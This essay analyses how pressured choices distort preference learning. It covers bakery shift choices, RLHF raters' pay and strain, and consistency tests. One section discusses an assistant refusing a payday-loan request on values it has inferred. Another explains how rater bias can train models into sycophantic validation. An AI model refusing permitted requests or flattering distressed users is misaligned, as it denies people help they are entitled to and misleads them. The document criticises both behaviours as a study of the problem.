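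Here cᵢ is the i-th choice, Cᵢ is the choice set, and V is the values she is estimating. A weight of 1 leaves the choice as it is, and a weight of 0 excludes it.

With two options and β set to 1, a worker's choice of nights adds w · log P(nights) to the sum. As the estimated preference for nights rises, this term increases at a rate of w · (1 − P(nights)), which is positive for any w above 0. Each pressured choice of nights therefore pulls the estimate towards nights. A smaller weight only weakens the pull, which leaves the estimate closer to other people's choices or, as with Luis, to the analyst's starting assumptions.

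At the bakery, a weight of about 0.2 would happen to give the correct figure of 36 per cent, but the analyst could find that weight only by already knowing the answer. If, without arrears, only 10 of the indebted workers would choose nights, the correct figure would be 28 per cent. No weight between 0 and 1 could produce that figure, because those weights give estimates from 30 to 50 per cent.

More data can also undo the correction. In an earlier example, a system wrongly assumed that a man who took a dangerous job could have had a safe one, and its belief that he hardly minded danger rose from 50 to 97.6 per cent. Down-weighting his acceptances gives these results:

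| Options assumed | Weight | Belief that he hardly minds danger, after one acceptance | After ten acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (includes a safe job) | 1 | 97.6% | over 99.9% |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 86% | over 99.9% |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 59% | 97.6% |
| Right (dangerous job or no job) | 1 | 50.5% | 54.5% |

If the system gives each acceptance made under desperation or duress a weight of 0.1, one acceptance does little harm, but ten mislead the system as much as one at full weight. If the system instead correctly models the options the person had, it can count every acceptance in full and still stay close to its initial estimate of the person's values.

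Down-weighting does work in some cases. If pressure only makes people err at random, it makes sense to rely on their choices less. It can also work on systematic errors if the data contain enough good choices about the same question and the analyst can tell which ones they are. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* tests this on questions that tend to trigger known errors of reasoning. The researchers trained a language model on answers in which the biased choice outnumbered the correct one by three to one. Another language model estimated the probability D that each choice reflected a bias, and the researchers set

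β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. A lower β reduces the influence of a comparison in much the same way as a lower weight. On the larger of two datasets, the resulting model gave the correct answer 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent for the model before this training. When the researchers used the same β for every comparison, the model was right about 1.7 per cent of the time, whether β was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. This is what one would expect, since turning everyone down equally leaves the biased answers with the same three-to-one majority. Halving the weight of all 100 bakery workers would likewise leave the estimate at 50 per cent.

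The success also depended on how well the judge recognised each kind of bias. Accuracy improved by over 80 percentage points for kinds it recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, but barely changed for kinds where it did little better than guess.

This method would be risky for pressured choices because the judge scores the answer a person picked, not the situation they were in. Someone who avoids the trap keeps full weight. That is reasonable if the question has a correct answer, but there is no correct shift at the bakery. An analyst who dropped only the 32 indebted workers who chose nights, and kept the 8 who chose days, would estimate that 18 of 68 workers, or 26 per cent, prefer nights, which is lower than the rate among the savers. Any down-weighting should depend on the pressure people were under, not on what they chose.

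Even when all choices are weighted equally, some people influence the result more than others. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) analyses what happens when standard RLHF fits one set of values to people who differ. For normally distributed data, the result is a weighted average in which each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over the comparisons, where p is their probability of picking one of the two answers. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 for someone who is undecided and about 0.05 for someone who picks the same way 95 per cent of the time. A person who urgently needs something and reliably chooses it may therefore already have less influence than someone who hardly cares.

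### Keeping the choice and changing the description

To reinterpret a choice, the analyst keeps its weight at 1 and corrects the model of the situation. She uses the options the person really had and adds a term for circumstances. For the bakery's indebted workers, a simple version is

P(nights) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v + k · s)))

where v is how much they prefer nights without arrears, s is 1 if they are in arrears and 0 if not, and k is the extra pull of cash in hand when the rent is overdue. A rate of 45 per cent without arrears gives a v of −0.20. A rate of 80 per cent with arrears gives a v + k of 1.39, so k is 1.59. To predict what they will do once the fund has cleared their debts, the analyst sets s to 0.

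She can then learn from pressured choices instead of excluding them. Suppose that next year only 60 per cent of the new workers in arrears choose nights. If cash influences them as much as it did the last group, the model predicts that 23 per cent would have chosen nights had they not been in arrears, so this group seems to like nights less than the last one did.

The method depends on an accurate estimate of k. If the analyst overestimated it and thought that just 4 of the 40 would choose nights without arrears, her answer would be 22 per cent. This is 14 points too low, an error as large as that from pooling, which is 14 points too high. Bernheim and Rangel considered reinterpreting the choices of people who misperceive their options by working out which options those people thought they had. They suspected that economics, neuroscience and psychology usually couldn't do this. The bakery's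 problem is easier because the workers know their options and the arrears are recorded.

Reinterpretation can also become an excuse for ignoring what people choose. Bernheim imagines an economist who learns that a man never orders salad and theorises that he really prefers it but orders other food out of habit. If the man wouldn't order salad in any setting, Bernheim doesn't accept that the man would be better off with it. An analyst who claims that indebted workers want something other than what they chose should likewise be able to point to workers who chose differently once their arrears were gone.

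The economist Robert Sugden objects more broadly that this kind of work tends to credit people with the latent preferences of an inner rational agent. Thoma (2021) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework can survive the objection if economists rethink why they defer to choices. The bakery's analyst can predict how many people will choose nights after the fund opens, and check her prediction, without assuming an inner agent. She would need a further argument to say that those choices, rather than their earlier ones, show what is good for them.

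### Confounding and overlap

The estimate of k is unreliable if workers in arrears differ from other workers in ways the analyst hasn't recorded. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, use the theory of causal inference to work out when a reward model can predict people's preferences in situations where nobody has observed them. Two of their conditions matter most here:

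- **No unrecorded confounding.** Nothing outside the data affects both the situation people are in and what they choose. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask a chatbot more specialised questions than other users do and also like more technical answers.
- **Overlap.** Every kind of person has some chance of being in every kind of situation.

At the bakery, caring for relatives by day is a confounder if it makes people more likely both to owe rent and to want night shifts. The analyst can adjust for it by recording who has caring duties and comparing carers in arrears with carers who have savings. But if every carer is in arrears, there is no overlap, and she can't separate the effect of caring from that of the debt.

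Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show how much overlap matters in an experiment with chatbot ratings. Some simulated raters cared about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, and each goal had a matching kind of prompt. The researchers varied how often raters saw matching prompts, from half the time to always. When raters saw only matching prompts, all three reward models scored below 55 per cent on mismatched cases, where guessing would score 50. Accuracy rose with overlap, as raters saw more mismatched prompts. One model did better because the researchers trained it to discard features of the text that only revealed the rater's goal. But they think changes to a model's design can help only to a limited extent, and recommend randomised or targeted data collection.

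The reward models in this experiment also had an advantage that real systems often lack, because the researchers supplied each rater's goal. A designer may not know who is under pressure. One who does will learn more from a few choices by carers whose arrears have been cleared than from thousands more by carers facing eviction.

### When nobody recorded the pressure

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's data. In its example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' ratings. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose that the information inconveniences each of the 80 per cent who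 don't need it by 1 unit and benefits each of the others by 20. Including it would benefit users by 3.2 units on average, but 80 per cent of comparisons would favour leaving it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when comparisons are spread evenly over all pairs of options, standard preference learning ranks each option by the average share of comparisons it wins, a voting rule known as the Borda count. This rule doesn't directly account for how much an option matters to the people who choose it. They also prove that if some of the context is hidden, no method can always recover each option's average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. An analyst who pools pressured and unpressured choices without recording which is which therefore can't rely on a larger sample to tell them apart.

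The bakery's analyst may be able to detect that her recorded features leave something out. Siththaranjan and colleagues train models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one, then calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the recorded features explain. On a dataset that combined helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, r² was 0.53. When they trained separate models on the two kinds of rating, it was 0.89 and 0.77. If r² rises similarly when the analyst splits her data by arrears, then arrears probably matter.

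A low r² doesn't show whether people disagree because of pressure or taste, and a high r² doesn't rule out pressure, since workers who were all behind on rent might all choose night shifts.

### Choosing a treatment

The right treatment depends on what the pressure did to the choice. An analyst can ask the following questions in order and stop at the first that applies:

1. **Did the person misunderstand the options, or have only one?** Exclude the choice. If this removes many people of one kind, look for choices that similar people made with understanding and real alternatives, and use inverse-probability weights to restore the group's share.
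2. **Did the pressure only make errors more random?** Down-weight the choice, or lower β for it, by an amount based on measured error rates.
3. **Did the person understand the options, and is there evidence of what people like them choose without the pressure?** Reinterpret the choice at full weight, and test how the answer changes with different estimates of the relieved rate.
4. **Is there no such evidence?** Keep the choice as evidence of what people do under that pressure, and give a range for what they would do without it.

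If the bakery's analyst doesn't know how many indebted workers would choose nights if they had no arrears, but is confident that the threat of eviction doesn't put anyone off nights, the number is between 0 and 32. Adding the 18 savers gives a range of 18 to 50 per cent for the whole workforce. The bakery could start with a rota that is easy to change. To find out where in that range the answer lies, it could clear some workers' arrears before they choose their shifts.

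## Checking the ratings used to train language models

Engineers who train language models on people's ratings often know little more than which reply a rater preferred, while the bakery's analyst at least knew which workers were behind on their rent.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her landlord wants her out by the end of the month, and the model drafts two replies. One consoles her for four paragraphs, telling her that she has done nothing wrong. The other offers a sentence of sympathy, then explains how to apply for emergency housing and by when. Someone marks the consoling reply as better, and in RLHF that rating helps determine how the model will answer other people facing eviction.

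Pressure could have produced the mark in at least three ways. A paid rater with fifteen minutes for the task may have picked the longer reply because it looked thorough, or because she expected her reviewers to pick it. A rater worn down by weeks of distressing conversations may have come to like consoling replies more than she used to. Or the woman herself may have clicked the thumbs-up because the reply was what she needed to hear that night.

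### Raters' working conditions

A preference rater decides which of several replies is better, which leaves more room for her own tastes and mood than a content moderator has when deciding whether a text breaks a rule. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes people paid to make ChatGPT less toxic, whose work was closer to moderation. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from moderation and safety labelling, and they know of no public evidence that such strain carried over into preference ratings.

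However, preference raters can encounter distressing material in their own work. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wants, and rate and critique several replies. Some of the conversations contain sensitive personal details.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 American data workers by the trade union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, has the fullest recent figures on pay. Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Eighty-six per cent worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and a quarter relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, but only 30 per cent said they were paid when no tasks were available. A union that campaigns on pay may attract unhappy respondents,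 and the term "data workers" also covers people who don't compare chatbot replies.

Reports on GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies Google with raters for its Gemini models, describe similar pressure. It had about 1,400 raters, some of whom earned only two-thirds of their coworkers' wages after staffing agencies took a cut, according to The Nation (2025). More than 200 contractors lost their jobs without warning in two rounds of layoffs, according to WIRED's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a report about a rater whose time for each task shrank from 30 minutes to 15. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, sometimes more.

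Better-paid raters can be desperate too. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows an out-of-work writer it calls Katya. She took a job with Mercor, a company that sells training data, while urgently looking for somewhere to live. The pay was good, but the project stopped two days after she started. Mercor then offered her work rating chatbot conversations, and she accepted. The induction session was 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she worked until she had to sleep.

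### How pay can change a label

These reports describe the pressure on raters but don't measure what it did to their labels. A simple extension of the Boltzmann choice model shows what it could do. A rater's click affects her pay as well as the training data, so with β set to 1, the probability that she marks the consoling reply is

P(consoling) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v + m × g)))

Here v is how much better she thinks the consoling reply is, g is the extra pay she expects from marking it, and m is her marginal value of money. Suppose she thinks the practical reply is better by 1 unit, so v is −1. She also believes that her reviewers like warmth and that agreeing with them is worth $2 to her on average.

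| Marginal value of $1 | Probability that she marks the consoling reply |
|---|---|
| 0 (she ignores the pay) | 27% |
| 0.2 | 35% |
| 1 | 73% |

The rater's opinion of the replies is the same in every row. In the last row, she favors consoling replies because she is short of money and has guessed that her reviewers want them, but an engineer who sees only the labels would conclude that she likes consolation.

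Companies can create this incentive by accident if they judge raters by how often they agree with an expert. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who judges a comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. Suppose that on the eviction question an expert would pick the consoling reply 80 per cent of the time, and a careful rater with different tastes would pick it 30 per cent of the time. The two would agree 38 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2). The same rater would agree with the expert 50 per cent of the time by flipping a coin and 80 per cent of the time by always marking the consoling reply, so careful and honest work gets the lowest score on questions like this one.

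Quotas that reward speed do less harm if hurried raters choose at random than if they all take the same shortcut, such as picking the longer reply. If careful raters prefer a reply 70 per cent of the time and half of all labels are random, that reply is chosen 60 per cent of the time, so the measured preference is too weak but in the right direction. Some raters also use AI to do the work. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) describes contractors who lost their jobs for this. Labels produced this way may reflect another model's preference.

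### A model of strained raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's subject is strain that changes what a rater likes. They suggest that people who work under sustained stress may start to prefer replies that acknowledge emotion at once, validate it without conditions and delay any practical advice. Their model begins with a mixture. If a fraction f of labels comes from raters in a strained state, and strain raises the probability of preferring a certain reply by d, then

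average preference = p₀ + f × d

where p₀ is the preference without strain. The number of raters does not appear in the formula, so hiring more of them under the same conditions doesn't dilute the shift.

Suppose that raters without strain would be evenly split between the two replies to the woman facing eviction. With f at 0.20 and d at 0.15, the average preference for the consoling reply rises by 3 percentage points, and training carries the shift through as follows:

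1. The reward model sees a preference of 53 per cent instead of 50.
2. To fit it, the reward model must score the consoling reply higher by ln(0.53/0.47), which is about 0.12.
3. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the version it started from. At the ideal end point, the shift multiplies the odds of the consoling reply by exp(0.12/λ).

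The result depends heavily on λ. The values in the last column below hold if these two replies are the only possible ones and the model was equally likely to give either before training.

| Penalty strength, λ | Odds of the consoling reply multiplied by | How often the model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |

With a weak penalty, training turns a barely detectable preference among raters into the model's usual behaviour. This happens whether or not the raters are under strain: if well-rested raters preferred the consoling reply 53 per cent of the time, training would multiply the odds of that reply by the same factor of 3.3. However, real training stops short of the ideal end point, and later stages may dilute or override the effect.

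Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add a calculation for raters who share the same employer, schedule and content. In a standard formula from survey research, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the size of each cluster and ρ measures how alike its members' answers are. With clusters of 200 and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. Clustering makes the 3-point shift much harder to detect, though it doesn't enlarge it. For an evenly split question, the standard error is about 1.6 points with 1,000 independent raters and 7.2 points with 48.

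Two common quality checks would also miss the problem. Raters under the same strain tend to agree with one another, so high agreement between them does not rule out bias. And a reward model that has learned the bias will score well if engineers test it on held-out ratings from the same workforce.

The hypothesis leads to five predictions:

1. The longer raters have been exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation.
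2. In an affected model, the validating style is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral questions.
3. Models trained by different groups of raters under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
4. On prompts from people in distress, affected models offer more validation relative to practical redirection.
5. On borderline prompts, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models lean towards supportive conversation and away from formulaic refusals.

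Only the first is about raters, and testing it requires records that companies don't publish. The others are about models' replies, which could show the same pattern if a company had deliberately built a warm chatbot. Even if exposure and preference were associated, the cause could be that longer-serving raters get different tasks.

Nobody has yet measured the effect in real RLHF data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose illustrative values for f, d and ρ, and their proposed pilot study would test whether their measures of a model's style are reliable, not whether strain caused the style. The direction of the shift is also uncertain, since an exhausted rater might instead become impatient with emotional replies. The formula is still a good reason to collect the missing records, because it applies to any bias that many raters share, whatever its cause, and to AI judges as well. A model that strongly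 favors validation can pass that preference on to a new model by grading the comparisons, without any human rater.

### When users rate replies in distress

The woman facing eviction knows more about her situation than any contractor, so her own rating is valuable, but she makes it on one bad night. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that a health assistant trained on patients' ratings could learn to say what comforts them in the moment instead of what helps them over time.

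Ratings from calm users can't be relied on to outweigh those from distressed users. People in crisis may supply a small share of the ratings in a whole dataset, but they supply nearly all the ratings of replies to prompts written in crisis, so f is close to 1 for those prompts. With the same d of 0.15, an even split becomes 65 per cent in favour of the consoling reply, the reward gap becomes 0.62, and at a penalty strength of 0.1 the odds of that reply rise by a factor of about 490.

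The woman's thumbs-up is good evidence that the reply comforted her, which matters to someone in her position. But she gave it before she could know whether she would miss the deadline for her housing application, so it can't reliably show whether the reply helped her apply. A designer could show her both replies a week later and ask her to rate them again, with separate questions about which was kinder and which was more useful. Some people won't answer, perhaps including those who lost their homes, so the later ratings need the same checks for missing people as any other follow-up survey.

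Contractors who weren't in crisis can give a second opinion on users' ratings. Internal documents seen by Cox show OpenAI's raters training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter and agree. Under one guide, replies should be "appropriately warm". The raters have to judge how much warmth is appropriate, so if they were under a shared strain, their judgments would be less useful for correcting users' ratings.

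### Consistency tests and steady bias

To find bad ratings, companies usually look for inconsistent ones. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether a rater gives similar answers when the same item is shown again later, when its wording changes but its meaning doesn't, when the two replies being compared swap places, and when different items raise the same issue.

They applied such tests to two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests were. The median rater gave pairs of similar items scores at least 15 points apart, out of 100, more than half the time in PRISM and about a third of the time in PluriHarms. One person scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored two equivalent requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

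To test whether raters' inconsistency affects the overall verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues divided the PluriHarms raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. They drew five raters at a time and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. Filtering out the less consistent half flipped the majority judgement on 18.6 per cent of prompts. The more consistent half also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency wasn't just random variation around a shared opinion.

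The 18.6 per cent doesn't mean that filtering corrected those judgements. In a more detailed count, 17 prompts flipped when only the consistent half of the raters voted, but 11 flipped when only the inconsistent half did, so removing either half changes many verdicts. The measure of consistency is also debatable. It compares how much a rater's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Someone who carefully distinguishes mild requests from severe ones on the same theme could look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

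They also found no sign that raters with lower incomes were less consistent. This is some evidence against treating poor raters as careless, although annual income is a weak indicator of whether someone had an overdue bill on the day she rated.

A consistency filter is even less useful against pressure that pushes a rater steadily in one direction. Suppose an unstrained rater picks the consoling reply 50 per cent of the time and a strained rater picks it 65 per cent of the time. If each sees the same comparison twice and answers independently, the strained rater repeats her answer 54.5 per cent of the time (0.65² + 0.35²) and the unstrained rater 50 per cent, so strain makes a rater look slightly more reliable. In an extreme case, a filter might remove half of the unstrained raters and none of the strained ones. The strained share would then rise from a fifth to a third, and the bias from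 3 percentage points to 5.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary but not sufficient, because a rater can interpret the instructions in the same odd way every time. A designer can learn more from repeated items by choosing when to show them and checking which way the answers change. If raters see the comparison once before a stressful month and once after it, they still repeat their answers half the time, the same rate as raters who aren't under strain. But 32.5 per cent of the strained raters' answers move towards the consoling reply and 17.5 per cent move away from it, compared with 25 per cent in each direction without strain.

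### Test questions and pay

On three of the four preference datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 comparisons to judge one rater with reasonable accuracy, because so many comparisons are close. They propose instead repeating some items and counting how often the rater agrees with herself. If a fully attentive rater would give the same answer 95 per cent of the time, one who is attentive on 95 per cent of items agrees with herself about 93 per cent of the time, and one who is attentive on 80 per cent of items about 86 per cent of the time. Raters aren't marked down for unusual tastes under this method. But because it assumes that careless raters answer at random, a consistently biased rater would get a perfect score.

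Companies also use test questions with known answers, called golden questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these should have near-certain answers and look like ordinary items. They suggest using an existing reward model to find comparisons with an obvious winner, then having experts review them. In an experiment with 90 raters, they compared such questions with ones that openly told the rater which option to select. Results on the disguised questions better predicted a rater's accuracy on the rest of the work.

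Golden questions can identify people who aren't reading, but they are a weak test for strain. In the Bradley-Terry model, strain that raises a rater's chance of choosing one reply from 50 to 65 per cent on a close call would lower her accuracy only to about 95 per cent on a question she would otherwise get right 97 per cent of the time. The test can also be circular. If the reward model that selects the questions has already learned to favour consoling replies, some of its "obvious" answers will be consoling ones and raters who disagree will fail, so the expert review is important.

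Liu, Wang and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises in proportion to measured quality. Under both, the company does worse than it could if it observed quality perfectly, but the gap shrinks faster under proportional pay as the company checks more items. Increasing the checks from 25 to 100 cuts the gap to roughly a quarter of its size under proportional pay and to about 42 per cent under a threshold. A threshold can also make a single answer very valuable to a rater who is close to losing her bonus and so has the most reason to guess what the checker wants.

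A company can weaken the incentive to guess by reducing either m or g in the pay formula. Adequate hourly pay that covers waiting time should reduce m, because $2 matters less to someone who can already pay their rent. Keeping bonuses small and basing them on clear-cut questions rather than agreement about matters of taste reduces g. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend realistic time limits, pay that doesn't penalise careful thought, and an "unsure" option that raters can use without losing money.

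### What to log

A dataset that contains only prompts, replies and labels can't show which kind of pressure the raters were under, so the company or its contractor needs to record the conditions as they work.

| Record | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| Pay rate, bonus rules and whether waiting time is paid | Labels that change when the pay rules change |
| Time allowed, time taken and position in the shift | Haste and fatigue |
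| Recent share of distressing prompts, including any moderation work | Drift after exposure |
| Contractor, team and work schedule | Clusters of raters under the same conditions |
| Versions of the guidelines and of the model being rated | Changes in labels that have nothing to do with the raters' state |
| Answers to repeated items, with dates and the direction of any change | Steady bias that an agreement score would miss |
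| Use of "unsure" and of AI tools | Missing opinions, and labels that came from another model |
| Whether a rater or the user gave the rating, and any later rating by the user | Judgements that change after a crisis |

Companies should be careful about asking individual raters about their debts or mental health. Katya and most of the other workers in the 凤凰网 article asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation, and people who fear it are unlikely to answer an employer honestly. An outside researcher could collect the answers anonymously and keep them from anyone who decides pay or contracts.

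A company can't be fully sure of causes from logs alone, because the busiest teams may also get the hardest prompts. It could learn more by randomly choosing some raters to work under better conditions, such as 30 minutes per task instead of 15 or a flat hourly rate instead of a bonus, and having everyone rate the same comparisons. If each rater labels one close call, about 170 raters in each group would give the company an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift from 50 to 65 per cent. It should assign the better conditions at random within each team, so that differences between teams aren't mistaken for effects of the pay or the time limit.

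## Acting on what has been inferred

A company that has checked its choice data and its ratings still has to decide what its system should do when a person in trouble asks for help. Suppose Rosa owes her landlord $900 and has an eviction hearing on Friday. She asks an AI assistant to help her get a payday loan. At the typical price of $15 per $100 for two weeks, the fee is $135. She can't repay $900 all at once, so she expects to renew the loan for six months. She would pay 13 fees, a total of $1,755, and still owe the $900.

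The assistant's designer may have good reason to doubt that this request shows what Rosa values, but that doubt isn't a reason to refuse it.

### Honouring a choice and learning from it

Honouring a choice means helping someone carry it out, or at least not getting in the way, while learning from it means changing an estimate of what they want. A system can do either without the other. If the assistant helps Rosa borrow but leaves the loan out of its estimate of her tastes, she may keep her flat without seeing loan offers for the next year. If she asks it to forge a payslip for the lender, it can refuse and still learn how badly she wants to stay in her flat.

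*Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (Zwolinski, 2007) gives two reasons for respecting a choice. The first is that the choice may be an exercise of the person's autonomy. Zwolinski might think that his neighbour's religion is false and harmful to the neighbour, but he may not force him to give it up for his own good. The second is that a choice is evidence of what someone prefers, which can matter even if she isn't free. Zwolinski imagines two kidnappers who each ask a captive which of two meals she would like. One serves the meal she asks for, and the other deliberately serves the one she didn't. The second kidnapper wrongs his captive in a further way, beyond kidnapping her.

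The captive's answer may be little evidence of what she would order in a restaurant, but it is a good reason to serve her that meal tonight. Similarly, Rosa's request is weak evidence of how she would like to manage her money in an ordinary month, but much stronger evidence of what she wants done before Friday.

Zwolinski claims only that such choices give people a right against interference. He thinks anyone may try to talk a worker out of taking a sweatshop job, or open a better factory and compete for her. By the same reasoning, an assistant may warn Rosa about the fees and look for something cheaper. It may even decline to fill in the form, because she can still apply herself, whereas a legal ban would take the loan away. But if she can't manage the application without help, declining comes close to blocking the loan.

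### Three policies for the loan

An assistant, a loan-comparison site and a city housing office could each respond to people like Rosa in three ways.

| Policy | Assistant | Comparison site | Housing office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out the choice | Sends the loan application | Shows the payday loans she searched for | Leaves payday lending alone |
| Act on the inferred value | Refuses, because it estimates that she wants less debt | Hides the loans | Asks the legislature to ban them |
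| Widen the options | Asks the landlord to accept instalments and looks for rent aid | Lists cheaper credit and rent aid first | Pays arrears or funds cheap loans |

Whether carrying out the choice would help her depends on whether the loan would save the flat. Suppose Rosa thinks that losing it would cost her $4,000 in moving, storage, a new deposit and missed work. If she pays the fees either way, and p is the chance that she loses the flat anyway, the loan is worth taking if

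1,755 + 4,000p < 4,000

so p must be below about 56 per cent. An assistant that simply sends the application never finds out whether Rosa has thought about this.

Acting on the inferred value could be worse. The assistant may have learned that many payday borrowers want to borrow less in future, and this may well be true of Rosa, but that preference is about the coming months. If the assistant refuses her for that reason and the loan would have saved the flat, its mistake costs her $2,245 ($4,000 minus $1,755).

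Looking for other options could save her much more. A $900 loan at 28 per cent a year, repaid in six monthly instalments, costs about $75 in interest, which is $1,680 less than the payday loan. Even a one-in-ten chance of getting it is worth $168 to her on average. But the search could use up the time she has left, so the assistant should prepare the payday application first, then agree with Rosa on a time on Thursday when it will send the application if nothing better has turned up. It can use what it has inferred about her dislike of debt to decide where to look, but she should decide whether to borrow.

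The comparison site has less reason to do this if it earns a commission on each loan. The housing office can help more than the assistant can, because it may be able to pay the arrears itself. It can also do more harm if it cites thousands of loans like Rosa's as proof that tenants are content with payday credit.

### Whether to block the loan altogether

Zwolinski argues against bans on the grounds that most sweatshop workers choose their jobs, even if their options are very poor. Their choice is strong evidence that the job is the best of those options, so taking it away will probably harm them. Most doubts about pressured choices don't undermine this argument, because in Rosa's case it depends only on her preferring the loan to eviction. It is weaker if she has misunderstood the fees, or if banning the loan would lead someone to offer her something better.

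A related principle, which Alan Wertheimer named the non-worseness claim, concerns the lender. If the lender has a right not to lend to Rosa, and a harsh loan is no worse for her than no loan, then making the loan can't be morally worse than turning her away. *Price Gouging, Non-Worseness, and Distributive Justice* (Zwolinski 2009) uses the claim to defend price gouging as permissible, though not necessarily virtuous. The blog post *Exploitation, Social Justice* points out that one could draw the opposite lesson, that neglecting people is worse than we thought. Landstrom replies to the non-worseness claim by arguing that some choices are "oppressive double binds", which restrict people's agency and help to maintain injustice, and that those who benefit from the injustice have a duty not to put its victims in that position.

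Radin (1987), in *Market-Inalienability*, applied the idea of a double bind to the sale of sex and reproductive services. Allowing such sales may deepen the oppression of the women who sell. But banning them without a large redistribution of wealth and power forces these women to stay in circumstances they consider worse. *The Double Bind Revisited* (2025) discusses a newer version of the problem, in which a ban on paying for intimate labour may increase exploitation because people will still expect women to do it out of altruism.

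Radin thought each case needed its own answer. She supported a ban on selling babies, partly because the baby has no say. For prostitution she proposed "incomplete commodification", under which a woman could legally sell sex but nobody could recruit her or act as her broker. A similar rule for payday loans would let Rosa borrow but forbid anyone to earn a commission by steering her towards the loan. She could still take the loan if it were her best option, and the comparison site would no longer have an incentive to hide better ones.

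In *Democracy & “Noxious” Markets*, Satz (2023) is more willing to restrict trades. *I am Debra Satz, co-host of the ‘Philosophy Talk’ radio show* lists four marks of a noxious market: weak agency (such as poor information), vulnerability and inequality between the traders, harm to individuals, and harm to society. Rosa's loan has at least the second. But Satz warns that a ban may only drive a market underground, as it has with kidneys, and she looks for remedies for the underlying problem. If lenders know much more than borrowers, for example, the remedy might be better information or a cap on interest.

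*Coercion, contract and the limits of the market* (Basu, 2007) opens with an argument against a cap on interest rates. In 1995 Basu wrote to a Californian judge on behalf of a man who had lent a restaurateur $500,000 at 12 per cent, when the legal limit was 11. Basu thought the limit unreasonable because both men had expected to gain. He also rejects the common view that courts should void contracts between very unequal parties, because the rich would then stop signing contracts with the poor, who would struggle to get loans.

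His own reason for blocking some trades is that a contract may harm nobody else when one person signs it, but harm many people when it becomes common. In this illustration of his model, everyone starts with 100, signing is worth 5 to the signer, and everyone loses 20 if a great many people sign:

| | Someone who signs | Someone who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Few people sign | 105 | 100 |
| Many people sign | 85 | 80 |
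| The law bans the contract | – | 100 |

Each signer gains 5 whatever the others do, so many people sign and end up with 85, when a ban would have left them with 100. Basu compares the signatures to grains of sugar in coffee to explain how they can be harmless one at a time and still add up to a harm. One more grain makes no noticeable difference, but a large enough number does.

Basu applies this to "yellow-dog" contracts, in which American workers gave up the right to join a union in return for a job, until a 1932 law ended them. If many firms offered such contracts, jobs without the clause might get worse, which would hurt workers who would never sign. The case for a ban then rests on the harm to those who refuse, not on the claim that signers don't know what is good for them. Basu has proved only that this can happen, and he accepts that someone would still have to show that it does happen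 in real markets.

Payday loans might work in the same way. A landlord who knows that any tenant can borrow $900 overnight has less reason to accept instalments. If enough tenants borrow, those who would never take a payday loan may lose the chance to pay late. A legislature that found good evidence of this would have a reason to restrict the loans, preferably while funding rent aid. But the same evidence wouldn't be a good reason for an assistant to turn Rosa away this week, because one refusal won't change how her landlord behaves by Friday. An assistant with millions of users applies one policy to all of them, so its designer is in a position closer to the legislature's and should check whether landlords become less flexible as the assistant arranges more loans.

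### When a company uses need to set pay and prices

The formula for correcting a low asking price can also be used in reverse, to predict the lowest pay someone will accept. That amount is v/m, where v is now how much she minds the work and m is her marginal value of money, so an employer who knows m can work out how little to offer.

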